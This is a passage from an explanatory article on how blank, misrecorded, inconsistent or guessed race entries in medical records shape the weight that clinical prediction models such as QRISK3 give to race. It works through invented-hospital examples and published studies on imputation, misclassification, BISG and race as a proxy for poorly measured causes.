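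One model predicted shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. Patients with no recorded race were among those at highest risk, along with Black and Asian patients, and White patients had the lowest risk. Patients with no recorded ethnicity, however, had a lower risk than either Hispanic or non-Hispanic patients. Bosschieter and colleagues say the reason is unclear.

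Under a simple explanation, such as clerks skipping the most urgent cases, both weights would point in the same direction. The difference may also be partly noise. Race was missing for 4.8% of the 82,889 births in this model, or about 4,000. At the average rate, those births would include only about 130 cases of shoulder dystocia. The error bars, which reflect how much the weights varied when the researchers retrained the model on random subsets of the data, overlapped for some race categories. The study is good evidence that models assign weights to missing entries, but weak evidence about the size or direction of any particular weight.

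### Dropping, labeling or guessing

Developers must decide how to handle blank race entries before training a model, and each option relies on an assumption about the patients whose race is missing. The invented hospital, where the true odds ratio for B against A is 1, shows how much the choice matters.

| Treatment of the 280 blanks | Death rate, A | Death rate, B | Odds ratio, B against A |
|---|---|---|---|
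| Drop the patients | 11.2% | 9.9% | 0.87 |
| Use an "unknown" category | 11.2% | 9.9% | 0.87 |
| Assign them in proportion to the recorded groups | 11.4% | 10.1% | 0.87 |
| Assign them all to A | 11.5% | 9.9% | 0.84 |
| Assign them all to B | 11.2% | 11.2% | 1.00 |

Only the last option gives the right answer, because every blank in the example belongs to group B, which nobody could know from the data.

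Researchers who **drop patients** with no race entry assume that the remaining patients can represent them. Lee considers this valid only when data are missing completely at random. The condition for a regression coefficient is somewhat looser. Whether race is blank must be unrelated to the outcome once the model accounts for its other inputs. If the invented hospital measured severity accurately, dropping the blanks would not harm the comparison between A and B, but the model would still have nothing to use for the next patient whose race is blank. Dropping patients can also change the apparent death rates of whole groups. Ouyang and colleagues cite research on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes, in which state death rates by race changed when researchers linked the records to census data.

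**An "unknown" category** keeps every patient in the data, and it can work well for prediction as long as a blank means the same thing in the future as it did in the training data. If the model has no other measure of severity, 19.4% is the correct average risk of death for a patient with a blank entry at the invented hospital. It would be a mistake, though, to interpret the coefficients as facts about groups.

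**Imputation** means filling in a blank with an estimate made from other data. In multiple imputation, analysts fill in each blank several times with plausible values, fit the model to each completed dataset, and combine the results so that they reflect the uncertainty in the estimates. The usual versions assume that data are missing at random. They fail at the invented hospital because the chance of a blank depends on race itself. Using severity to guess the missing races would give an odds ratio of 0.86, no better than dropping those patients. Some analysts instead guess race from names and addresses, which introduces other errors.

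In *Modeling Racial/Ethnic Differences in COVID-19 Incidence* (2022), Trangucci, Chen and Zelner model COVID-19 cases in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, and let the chance that a patient's race is recorded differ by race. Their model combines counts of cases with each recorded race, counts of cases with none, and census counts of who lives in each area. For instance, if areas with more Black residents have more cases without a recorded race, that suggests clerks record race less often for Black patients. Compared with this model, both multiple imputation and dropping cases without a recorded race understated the relative risk for non-White residents.

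Statistical methods can sometimes handle data that are missing not at random, although El Mir and colleagues are right that the standard ones usually don't account for how the gaps arose. The Michigan model requires outside information from the census and assumptions about how infection and recording vary from place to place. It estimates rates for groups and doesn't show how a hospital should handle one patient's blank entry.

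Filling blanks with **a default group** means assuming that nearly everyone with a blank entry belongs to it. At the invented hospital, this makes the false difference slightly larger, because the deaths of B patients with blank entries now count as A's.

A more cautious approach is to try several assumptions and see whether the conclusion holds. Lloyd and colleagues first treated all men of unknown ethnicity as White, then divided them in proportion to the known cases, then raised the minority share by half. The number of Black men with a new diagnosis was 2,402, 3,236 or 3,653, depending on the method. Including statistical uncertainty and differences between data sources, the estimated lifetime risk of a diagnosis ranged from 23.5% to 37.2% for Black men and from 13.2% to 15.0% for White men. The exact risk for Black men is quite uncertain, but it was higher than for White men under every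 assumption tried. *The Association Between Hispanic Ethnicity, Cholecystectomy, and Postoperative Mortality*, a study of gallbladder surgery, used a similar check, counting the 18.5% of patients with unknown ethnicity first as Hispanic and then as non-Hispanic.

### How the QRISK models treat blanks

QRISK3, one of the most widely used prediction models in medicine, puts patients with no recorded ethnicity in its first ethnic category, "White or not recorded", by default. Doctors in the United Kingdom use the model to estimate a patient's chance of developing heart disease or having a stroke within ten years. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle built it from the records of 7.89 million patients and described it in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* (2017). They used multiple imputation to fill in missing values for blood pressure, cholesterol,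 body mass index and smoking, but not for ethnicity.

Ethnicity was recorded for 64.9% of the women and 59.7% of the men. By the paper's counts, people with no entry made up 40% of the women and 45% of the men in the "White or not recorded" category, the reference for all the others. The 2008 version, QRISK2, used the same default on the assumption that at least 93% of patients without an entry would be White. In the QRISK3 data, about 82% of patients with an entry were White. If the same proportion of patients without an entry were White, between 7% and 9% of the reference category belonged to other groups.

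This mixing would slightly blur the differences between ethnic groups and so reduce the weight of ethnicity. But if people without an entry are healthier in ways the model does not measure, they could increase that weight by lowering the risk of the reference category, which makes every other group look higher-risk by comparison. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

The default also applies when doctors use the finished model. *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* followed QRISK3's working version in treating patients with no recorded ethnicity as White. *Survival Benefits of Statins for Primary Prevention* had no ethnicity data and used QRISK2's White setting for everyone. It notes that this underestimates risk for people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background and overestimates it for some others, including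 Black African and Chinese men. QRISK2 predicts almost twice the rate of heart disease and stroke for Pakistani men as for White men with the same other risk factors, so a blank entry would nearly halve a Pakistani man's predicted rate.

The developers have since changed their method. In *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues (2024) present a successor, QR4, which has a separate "White" category and uses multiple imputation for missing ethnicity. The White default would have been harder to defend in the new data, where 29% of patients with a recorded ethnicity were not White. Imputation still assumes that data are missing at random, and most ethnicity values had to be imputed in the test data from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, where only 35.5% of patients had an entry. The developers expect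 doctors to ask future patients for any missing information during the consultation, which would avoid the problem.

### When registration practice changes

The weight of an "unknown" column depends on how the hospital registered patients when the data were collected. If the invented hospital started recording everyone's race, the death rate among patients recorded as B would rise from 9.9% to 11.2%, even though no patient's health had changed. A model trained on the old data would still predict 9.9%, so better recording would make its predictions worse for group B. If a software fault then erased entries at random, the model would assign a 19.4% risk to the patients whose entries were erased, although their average risk was 11.2%.

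Registration practice varies between providers and can change quickly. In the study by Dean and Ruddle, the site where a patient received care was the most important factor in whether ethnicity was unknown, ahead of any patient characteristic. The share of unknowns was 12.6% at the NHS trusts that run acute hospitals and 39.7% at independent providers. Between 2008 and 2010, the share of new prostate cancer cases in England with unknown ethnicity rose from 23.4% to 28.7%, while the share of deaths with unknown ethnicity fell from 6.0% to 3.1%. A model trained on 2008 data would have learned a weaker link between missing ethnicity and survival than the one in the 2010 data.

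No experiment described here tested a model with an "unknown race" column at a different hospital from the one where it was trained. The closest evidence is about laboratory tests. Singh, Sato and Ohkuma, in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, trained models with and without indicators for missing measurements. When the models used a patient's whole stay to predict the outcome, the indicators improved the AUROC by 1.2% to 7.7%, and they still helped when the test patients came from a different hospital system. But when the models predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, hour by hour as they would on a ward, the version with indicators did slightly worse than the one without. It detected some cases earlier but raised more false alarms.

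Singh and colleagues also describe a 2019 competition to predict sepsis in which the organizers hid one hospital system's data from the entrants. Models scored substantially worse on that data, and the drop was larger for models that used elaborate information about missing values than for those that used simple indicators or none. Blank race entries might be even less reliable than missing lab tests as predictors at a new hospital, because doctors everywhere order more tests for sicker patients, while the reasons for a blank race entry vary from one front desk to the next.

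## Do wrong or varied categories make race count for more?

Random errors usually reduce the weight of race, but errors can increase it if clerks misrecord race at different rates for patients with and without the outcome. Inconsistent categories divide patients into small groups whose outcome rates can be high or low by chance.

In epidemiology, *misclassification* means putting a person in a category other than the one they would choose. It is *differential* if its rate depends on the outcome the model predicts, and *non-differential* if it doesn't.

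### Random errors and errors tied to the outcome

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 patients. The 1,000 who belong to a minority group have a 20% risk of a serious complication, and the 9,000 in the majority have a 10% risk. With perfect records, the measured gap between the groups is ten percentage points.

Suppose the clerks randomly misrecord 20% of minority patients as majority and 2% of majority patients as minority. The group recorded as minority then consists of 800 actual minority patients and 180 majority patients. Of these 980 people, 178 (18.2%) have the complication. Among the 9,020 patients recorded as majority, the rate is 10.2%, so the gap falls to 7.9 percentage points.

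Now suppose the errors depend on the outcome. Patients with complications stay longer, which gives staff more chances to correct a wrong entry. If every minority patient with the complication has the right entry, but clerks enter 30% of those without it as majority, the recorded minority shrinks to 760 people, of whom 200 have the complication. The gap rises to 16.6 points, although nobody's risk has changed.

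Errors tied to the outcome can also make a difference look smaller. Clerks might misrecord the race of 30% of the minority patients who have the complication, perhaps because these patients are too ill to answer questions, and record everyone else correctly. The measured gap then falls to 4.3 points.

| Errors | Wrong entries | Recorded minority | Recorded majority | Gap | Coefficient for minority |
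|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 points | 0.81 |
| Random | 380 | 18.2% | 10.2% | 7.9 points | 0.67 |
| Only minority patients without the complication | 240 | 26.3% | 9.7% | 16.6 points | 1.20 |
| Only minority patients with the complication | 60 | 14.9% | 10.6% | 4.3 points | 0.39 |

The 380 random errors shrink the gap by about two points, while 60 errors among the sickest minority patients shrink it by almost six. A hospital's overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of how much its records distort the weight of race. If clerks misrecorded the race of 60% of the minority patients with the complication, the minority would appear to have a lower complication rate than the majority, at 9.1% against 11.2%. *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (2024) also says that misclassification in health records can change the direction of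 an association as well as its strength.

Someone else has to record a dead person's race on an American death certificate. Mistakes have made official death rates for American Indian and Alaska Native people too low, hiding part of a real difference. *Life Expectancy of American Indian and Alaska Native Persons* (2025) avoided this problem by following a national sample of people who had reported their own race. The study put the group's life expectancy at 72.7 years, 6.5 years below the national average, according to *New Study Finds Underestimated Mortality Disparities* by the American Indian, Alaska Native and Native Hawaiian (AIANNH) Caucus. That gap is 2.9 times the official one, which implies an official gap of about 2.2 years. A model trained on the certificates would underestimate this group's extra risk.

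### How random is random enough?

The rule that random errors weaken an association has good support outside the study of race. *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, describes Spanish research on smoking and bladder cancer in which interviewers rated the quality of each interview. Smoking multiplied the odds of cancer by 7.7 in the high-quality interviews but by only 3.2 in the poor ones. Poor interviews were about equally common among people with cancer (9%) and people without it (7%), so inaccurate answers probably weakened a real association. But both estimates are imprecise, and their margins of error overlap.

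The same chapter includes an example in which less reliable information came with a stronger association. In research on the insecticide lindane and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer, the odds ratio was 1.3 when people reported their own exposure and 2.1 when relatives reported it for someone who had died. Differential errors may explain the difference, although IARC notes that other factors could too. Relatives also often answer for very ill hospital patients, including when a clerk asks about race.

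*How far from non differential* (2008) gives examples in which nearly random errors, or approximately non-differential misclassification, make an association look stronger than it is rather than weaker. In the invented hospital, suppose clerks still misrecord 2% of majority patients and 20% of minority patients without the complication, but only 9% of minority patients with it. The gap then returns almost exactly to its true size of ten points. If the 9% falls to 5%, the gap grows to 10.7 points, larger than the true one.

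A hospital would need separate error rates for patients with and without the outcome to know whether errors in its race records raise or lower the weight of race in a model. The accuracy studies described earlier mostly break errors down by group, age or place instead, which isn't enough to tell the direction of the effect in any particular model.

Errors in race can also coincide with errors in the outcome. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists this as an exception to the general rule. A badly run clinic might enter most patients as "Other" and also fail to record many of their diagnoses. Patients in the "Other" category would then seem healthier than they are, and a model would give the category a negative weight.

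### Each coefficient is a mixture

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, derive a formula for misclassification among any number of groups. In a linear regression with race as the only input, the estimated coefficient for a recorded group is, on average, a weighted mixture of the true effects of all the groups whose members ended up in it:

estimated effect of group *j* = Σ (share of people recorded as *j* who truly belong to *k*) × (true effect of *k*)

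The sum runs over every group *k*, including *j* itself. At the invented hospital, the random errors mean that the recorded minority is 81.6% truly minority and 18.4% truly majority, so its rate is 0.816 × 20% + 0.184 × 10% = 18.2%. With only two groups, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the share of the recorded minority who are truly minority (0.816) and the share of the recorded majority who are (0.022). This difference can't be greater than one, so random errors between two groups can't enlarge the gap, except by chance in a particular sample.

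The multiplier also depends on the size of the group. If the minority had only 100 members out of 10,000 and the clerks made errors at the same rates, 198 majority patients would join the 80 correctly recorded minority patients, and the gap would fall to 2.9 points. Random errors at given rates therefore shrink the gap most for the smallest groups. In the large census comparison described earlier, most patients recorded as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander had a different census answer, so a model would learn that category's weight mainly from people in other groups.

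This arithmetic works only if misrecorded patients have, on average, the same risk as their true group. It fails at the invented hospital if clerks misrecord only minority patients without the complication, because the correctly recorded minority patients then have a higher complication rate than the whole group.

### When guessed race made disparities grow

Xin and colleagues tested their formula on car insurance, not health care. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race and assigned each one the average premium for a hypothetical driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Every hypothetical driver had a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so race could be related to the premium only through age, sex and ZIP code. The researchers then replaced the self-reported race with an algorithm's estimate based on each voter's name and address.

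| Group | Self-reported race | Predicted by the mixture formula | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The figures are extra monthly premiums compared with White voters. About 74% of the people the algorithm labeled Black were Black and 22% were White, which lowers the average premium for that label. Among those labeled White, 11% were Black, which raises the White average. If this mixing had been the only problem, every disparity would have shrunk.

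In the actual data, using guessed race instead of self-reported race reduced the disparity by 14% for Asian voters and 6% for Hispanic voters, but increased it by 29% for Black voters and 16% for "Other". The likely reason is that the algorithm's guesses and the premiums both depend on address. The algorithm is more likely to label someone Black if they live in a mostly Black area, where premiums in these data tend to be higher, so the label "Black" contains information about location as well as race. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the disparity for Black voters was still 31% larger with guessed race. For the other groups, the two disparities were within about 5% of each other.

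Xin and colleagues also prove that the overall spread of predictions must shrink if errors move equal numbers of people in each direction between any two groups, which leaves group sizes unchanged. They describe the flows between Black and White voters as comparatively balanced, but this seems overstated, since the algorithm labeled 140,072 Black voters as White and 82,036 White voters as Black.

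The mixture formula is arithmetic, so it applies equally to a hospital. The 29% does not carry over, because an algorithm rather than a clerk made the errors and the outcome was a price. But errors in medical records and rates of illness also vary by neighborhood, so the same kind of inflation could occur in a medical model.

### Mix-ups between minority groups

With three or more groups, even random errors can increase the weight of one of them. Suppose the risk of some outcome is 10% for White patients, 12% for group A and 30% for group B. Groups A and B are the same size, and clerks record 20% of each group as the other. The recorded rates become 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 30% = 15.6% for A and 26.4% for B. B's gap with White patients falls from 20 points to 16.4, but A's nearly triples, from 2 points to 5.6.

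*Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* states the general rule. If people are misclassified at random between two categories, and neither is the reference, each category's odds ratio against the reference can rise or fall. Only the difference between the two categories is certain to shrink, unless most entries are wrong.

Clerks often confuse particular pairs of race categories, which may affect how much race counts in a model. When hospitals record Hispanic patients as "Other", or the reverse, the estimated risk for the group closer to the White average can shift toward that of the group further from it.

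### Small categories and chance

A category with few patients can get a large weight by chance. In a group of 20 patients with a true risk of 10%, the observed rate will be 20% or more about 13% of the time. About 12% of the time, no patient will have the outcome, and an ordinary logistic regression will push the coefficient for that group towards minus infinity. In a group of 2,000 with the same true risk, an observed rate of 20% would be practically impossible.

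Inconsistent codes make such accidents more likely. If a field contains ten categories of 20 patients, all with a true risk of 10%, there is a 76% chance that at least one category has an observed rate of 20% or more. One of the Michigan health systems described earlier had separate entries for "Black", "African American" and "Black or African American". A model would estimate a separate weight for each entry from a smaller sample, and the weights would differ by chance even if all the patients had the same risk.

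Decision trees are especially prone to finding chance patterns in a variable with many categories. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, and the software chooses each question by searching for the one that best separates patients with the outcome from those without it. A yes-or-no input such as diabetes allows only one question. If the software treats race as a single variable with many values, it can divide the values between "yes" and "no" in any combination. The race lists in the three Michigan systems have 6, 17 and 49 values, which allow 31, 65,535 and about 281 trillion divisions respectively. Instead of trying them all, the software can rank the categories by their observed outcome rates and look for the best place to cut the ranking, but this is also an efficient way to find differences that arose by chance.

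Suppose 200 patients all have a 10% risk, and ten meaningless codes are assigned to them at random, 20 patients to a code. If a tree separates the five codes with the highest observed rates from the other five, the rates in the two groups will typically be around 15% and 5%. That ten-point gap is as large as the real one at the invented hospital. A meaningless yes-or-no input that divides the same patients in half would typically show a gap of three or four points, so the tree would usually split on the codes instead.

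An importance score calculated from the training patients would count this accidental gap as predictive power. When the developers test the model on new patients, the codes don't improve its predictions, and their score drops to about zero.

One-hot encoding reduces the problem because each split in a tree then tests only one category. A field with 49 values has 49 possible splits instead of trillions, and a category with only a handful of patients rarely separates outcomes well enough for the tree to use it. But separate columns can make race seem less important than it is. If an analyst shuffles only the "African American" column, patients in the other two Black categories keep their values, and the importance score captures only part of the effect of race.

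Developers can limit the influence of small categories in several ways. *Regularization* adds a penalty for large weights during training, so a category gets a large weight only if this improves predictions for enough patients to outweigh the penalty. *Partial pooling* moves each category's estimate towards the overall average, and moves small categories furthest. One simple version adds 80 imaginary patients with the average risk to every category. If the average is 10% and four of 20 patients have the outcome, the estimate is (4 + 8) / (20 + 80) = 12% instead of 20%. For a category of 2,000 patients with the same observed rate of 20%, the estimate falls only to 19.6%. Developers can also set a minimum size for the groups in a decision tree.

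These methods can't distinguish a chance difference from a real one in a small group. If 20 patients truly have a 30% risk and six of them have the outcome, partial pooling gives an estimate of 14%. Partial pooling keeps a small group from getting an exaggerated weight, but it can also make the predictions for its members far too low.

### Codes that identify a hospital

A race code that only one hospital uses identifies where the patient received care. Suppose North and South hospitals each treat 700 White patients and 300 Black patients. The complication rate is 10% for both groups at North and 20% for both at South, which takes sicker patients. North's software uses the code "Black" and South's uses "African American". A developer combines the data without standardizing the codes or including the hospital as an input.

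| Race code | Patients | Complication rate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1,400 | 15% |
| Black (North only) | 300 | 10% |
| African American (South only) | 300 | 20% |

A model trained on these records would give "African American" a positive weight and "Black" a negative one, although race has nothing to do with the risk at either hospital. If a third hospital that uses the code "African American" adopted the model, it would predict South's risk for that hospital's Black patients. If the developer merged the two codes, every group would have a rate of 15% and race would have no weight. Adding a column for the hospital would also work here, because the model could estimate the difference between the two hospitals from their White patients.

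Hospitals can create such codes. In the United States, categories in medical records usually come from the lists of HL7, an organization that sets standards for health data, but *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) notes that health systems can adapt them. The managers of the national COVID-19 database described earlier translated most of the hospitals' codes but left some patients recorded as Asian Indian in a separate category. A model could use a leftover code like this to recognize the hospitals that sent it.

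### What broad groups hide

Merging small categories into broad ones reduces noise and removes most site-specific codes, but it also combines groups with different risks. The weight for "Asian" is an average over everyone in the group, yet diabetes, for example, is nearly twice as common in Indian patients as in Chinese patients. If the group's average risk is close to that of White patients, the weight will be near zero, even though the prediction matches the risk of neither Indian nor Chinese patients. The average will also be wrong at a hospital whose Asian patients come from a different mix of countries.

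Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, measured how much broad racial groups hide differences in a model's performance. They used 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital where patients could report either a broad group, such as "Asian", or a more specific one, such as "Asian - Chinese". They compared results for four broad groups with results for 26 detailed ones. They tested five models that did not take race as an input: two established scores based on vital signs and age, and three logistic regressions of their own, which predicted admission to hospital, death or intensive care, and a return visit within three days.

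Performance often varied more within a broad group than between the broad groups. The models performed worse for Brazilian patients than for White patients overall on all three outcomes. When predicting admission, they performed worse for Mexican and Colombian patients than for Hispanic patients overall, and better for Salvadoran patients. An audit that used only the four broad groups would have missed these differences.

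Some of the variation reflects how common the outcomes are in each group, not how well the models rank patients. For each of the three outcomes and four broad groups, Movva and colleagues checked whether any detailed group differed significantly from its broad group. At least one did in all 12 comparisons of false-positive rates, but in only six of the 12 comparisons of AUROC. A more common outcome can by itself raise the false-positive rate, as in the simulation by Ladin and colleagues, so the AUROC results are better evidence that some models work less well for some detailed groups.

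Small numbers are also a problem for the detailed groups. The researchers corrected for chance and for the number of comparisons, but they had only 774 visits by Korean patients. About 3% of all visits are followed by a return visit, so at that rate there would be around 23 return visits by Korean patients to learn from. The record contained only the broad category in 92% of visits by White patients and 83% of visits by Black patients, so most of the variation within those two groups may remain hidden.

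Detailed race categories are useful in an audit, where a noisy estimate for a small group can at least prompt someone to collect more data. In a model, the same noise would change patients' predicted risks, so detailed categories need large samples or strong pooling.

### Guessing race from a name and address

When race is missing, some analysts fill it in with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, or BISG. The method starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, according to census data. It then adjusts those shares using the groups that live in the person's area:

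P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (the same product summed over all races)

Here P(area | race) is the fraction of a group's national population that lives in that area. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black. One of them lives in an area that contains 0.01% of the country's White population and 0.05% of its Black population. The products are 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for White and 0.4 × 0.0005 = 0.0002 for Black, so the chance that the person is Black is 0.0002 / 0.00026, or 77%. If the person moved to an area with the two percentages reversed, the chance would fall to 12%.

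Researchers originally developed BISG to study racial disparities in health care. Xin and colleagues tested a later version that adds first names. Both versions assume that, within a racial group, a person's name gives no information about where they live. Relatives who share a surname and live near one another break this assumption. For a medical model, the guess's heavy dependence on address is a bigger problem. If people in an area are sicker because of pollution or poor access to care, the model may attribute part of the extra risk to race.

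A method of filling in missing race and ethnicity can be accurate overall and still misclassify most people in small groups. Li, Mosaddegh and colleagues (2026), in *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study*, used the records of 5,309 children with staph infections in Atlanta. They tested four methods of guessing race and ethnicity from age, sex, insurance and neighborhood characteristics, without surnames. On a test set of 554 children, accuracy ranged from 74% to 84% for race and from 87% to 91% for ethnicity. But the methods correctly identified only 16% to 33% of the Hispanic children, and at most 10% of those whose race was "Other".

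The 91% accuracy is only slightly better than the roughly 90% that would come from labeling every child non-Hispanic, since the study's figures imply that about 10% of the test children were Hispanic. All the test children had a known race and ethnicity. Children with no ethnicity on file lived in poorer neighborhoods with more Black residents, so the methods might be less accurate for the children whose data are missing. Li and colleagues recommend using imputed race as a stand-in for analysis, not as a replacement for what a patient would say.

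If an analyst trains a model on such guesses, most Hispanic children without an entry will count as non-Hispanic. By the mixture formula, this would usually reduce the weight of ethnicity. But if the methods identify Hispanic children mainly when they live in poor neighborhoods, the label could also reflect the extra risk of those neighborhoods, as happened with car insurance in North Carolina.

### Guessing race from a disease history

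Hospitals often remove names and addresses from records to protect privacy, so Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018), in *RIDDLE*, trained a neural network to guess race from a patient's age, sex and past diagnoses instead. They used 1.65 million records from New York and Chicago, with about 15,000 inputs, most of them codes for diagnoses and medical visits. The network sorted patients into White, Black, Hispanic and "Other" with an accuracy of 66.8%. Always guessing "Other" would have been correct for the 53.2% of patients in that category.

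High blood pressure was the most informative code, and it shifted the network's guess towards Hispanic and Black. Sickle cell anemia did the same, while Lyme disease shifted the guess towards White. Several other highly informative codes were for checkups, laboratory tests and mammograms, which may reflect access to care more than illness. Kim and colleagues suggest that jobs, access to preventive care, lifestyle and genetics could all contribute to these patterns. They tested the network only on patients whose race was known, and treated the missing entries as missing completely at random.

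Guesses of this kind can feed an assumed link between race and disease back into a medical model. Suppose 20% of 1,000 patients recorded as group A have high blood pressure, compared with 40% of 1,000 patients recorded as group B. Another 1,000 patients have no recorded race. Half of them actually belong to each group, and 30% of each half have high blood pressure. An analyst fills in the missing entries using only blood pressure, then measures how common high blood pressure is in each group.

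| Treatment of the 1,000 blanks | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use their true race | 23.3% | 36.7% | 13.3 points |
| Draw a race at random, using the probabilities in the known records | 20.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 points |
| Assign the most likely race | 11.8% | 53.8% | 42.1 points |

In the known records, two-thirds of patients with high blood pressure belong to group B. If the analyst assigns the most likely race, patients with no race entry go into B if they have high blood pressure and A if they don't, which more than triples the gap in high blood pressure between the groups. Random draws are much better, but they copy the pattern in the known records, so they are right only if the patients with blanks follow the same pattern. These patients don't, but the completed records make it look as if they do. With thousands of clues to a patient's race instead of one, the distortion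 for any single disease would probably be smaller.

Statisticians often recommend including the outcome when imputing a missing predictor, because leaving it out makes a real association look weaker. This advice is sound when the imputed values are drawn at random and the data are missing at random. Analysts go wrong when they keep only the single best guess for each missing entry, or treat the filled-in entries as new evidence that race and disease are linked.

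Prostate cancer research includes an example of this second mistake. In *Inferring Personalized and Race-Specific Causal Effects of Genomic Aberrations on Gleason Scores*, Chen, Edwards and colleagues (2020) looked for genetic changes in tumors that affect how aggressive the cancer is in Black and White men. Their main data came from 270 White and 43 Black patients who had reported their own race. They checked the results on 179 patients whose race was unknown, guessing it with a network similar to RIDDLE. They had trained the network on 112 genetic and clinical features from the patients with known race. It classified 144 of the 179 men as White, 22 as Black and 13 as Asian.

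Chen and colleagues then repeated their analysis on the 166 men whom the network had labeled Black or White. The racial patterns matched those in the main data in 36 of 39 comparisons, which the researchers present as an independent validation. But the network assigned the labels based on the men's resemblance to the Black and White patients in the main data, so the validation isn't independent. Some agreement would be likely even if the genetic differences between the original groups were due to chance, as they could easily be with only 43 Black patients. An independent test would need another group of men who had reported their own race.

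## When does race stand in for facts the record lacks?

A model can give weight to race even if every race entry is correct and race has no effect of its own. This happens when a cause of illness is more common in one racial group than another and the record measures that cause badly or not at all. Race then helps predict the outcome because it helps predict the missing information. Errors in the race field would obscure this effect, so the examples below assume that every entry is correct.

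### How a noisy measurement shifts weight to race

In this invented example, a patient's breathlessness score depends only on lifetime exposure to polluted air. Each unit of exposure adds 2 points. Group B has half a unit more exposure than group A on average, so its average score is 1 point higher. If the record contained everyone's exact exposure, a linear regression would give exposure a coefficient of 2 and race a coefficient of 0.

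A real record might contain only a rough estimate based on the patient's current address. The *reliability* of such an estimate is the share of its variation within a group that comes from true differences between patients. It ranges from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measurement.

Suppose the reliability is 0.6. Some readings are high only because of errors, so a patient whose reading is one unit above the group's average has, on average, a true exposure only 0.6 units above it. The regression therefore gives the reading a coefficient of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The half-unit difference between the groups' average readings now accounts for 0.6 points of the one-point gap in scores, and the regression assigns the other 0.4 points to race.

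In general, if *b* is the effect of the cause, *d* is the difference between the groups' averages, and *r* is the reliability within each group:

race coefficient = b × d − (b × r) × d = b × d × (1 − r)

| Reliability | Coefficient for recorded exposure | Coefficient for race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The formula assumes that errors are random and equally large in both groups. If the record also understated every group B patient's exposure by 0.3 units, the difference between the average readings would shrink to 0.2 units, and the race coefficient would rise from 0.4 to 0.76. If the errors are only random, averaging two independent readings that each have a reliability of 0.6 raises the reliability to 0.75 and lowers the race coefficient from 0.4 to 0.25.

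Economists use the same arithmetic to study hiring. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, consider employers who judge applicants by an imperfect test. The best estimate of an applicant's skill is r × (test score) + (1 − r) × (average skill of the applicant's group), so the group average gets more weight when the test is less reliable. Two applicants with the same score but from different groups get estimates that differ by (1 − r) × d, and multiplying this difference by *b* gives the race coefficient above.

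Training on more patients doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the estimate of 0.4 more precise and the coefficient more likely to be statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated studies that test whether one variable matters after adjusting for another. With large samples and moderately reliable measurements, the false-positive rate approached 100% in some cases.

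### Rough measures of income

Random error is one of several ways poor measurement can make race appear to have an effect it doesn't have. Kaufman, Cooper and McGee (1997), in *Socioeconomic Status and Health in Blacks and Whites*, list three others that affect studies of income and social status, including sorting people into broad categories. Suppose the risk of a disease is 20% for people who earn less than $25,000 and 12% for people who earn between $25,000 and $50,000, whatever their race, but the record says only "under $50,000". If three-quarters of the group B patients in that category earn less than $25,000, compared with one-quarter of the group A patients, the average risk is 18% for B and 14% for A. In a model, the four-point difference would appear as an effect of race.

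Analysts may use a neighborhood's average income in place of the patient's own, or a measure that means different things in different groups. For example, families in different groups may have the same income but very different savings.

Kaufman and colleagues used simulations and published examples to show that all these problems bias researchers towards finding an independent effect of race. Researchers often adjust for social status, find that a racial difference remains, and suggest that it may be genetic. Kaufman and colleagues consider that conclusion generally unwarranted, because the adjustment may have been too crude.

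### Lung size and sitting height

If race stands in for unmeasured facts, adding better measurements should make race less useful as a predictor. Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested this for lung function in *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*. Doctors measure how much air a patient breathes out and compare it with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Some formulas also use race, which is controversial.

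The study used two sets of healthy people aged 40 to 80 who had never smoked: 156,526 from UK Biobank, a British research database, and 3,367 from NHANES, a US national health survey. After adjustment for age and sex, Black participants breathed out 871 milliliters less than White participants in UK Biobank and 687 milliliters less in NHANES.

Shah and colleagues trained models on 125,220 of the British participants, starting with age, sex and height. They then added sitting height, which reflects the length of the trunk, followed by waist circumference and immigration status. At each step they trained one model with race and one without, and tested both on the remaining British participants and on the American ones. The table shows how much including race reduced the average error for Black participants.

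| Inputs other than race | UK Biobank | NHANES |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and height | 47.4% | 29.5% |
| + sitting height | 42.6% | 20.5% |
| + waist circumference | 40.3% | 0.9% |
| + immigration status | 24.8% | 10.7% |

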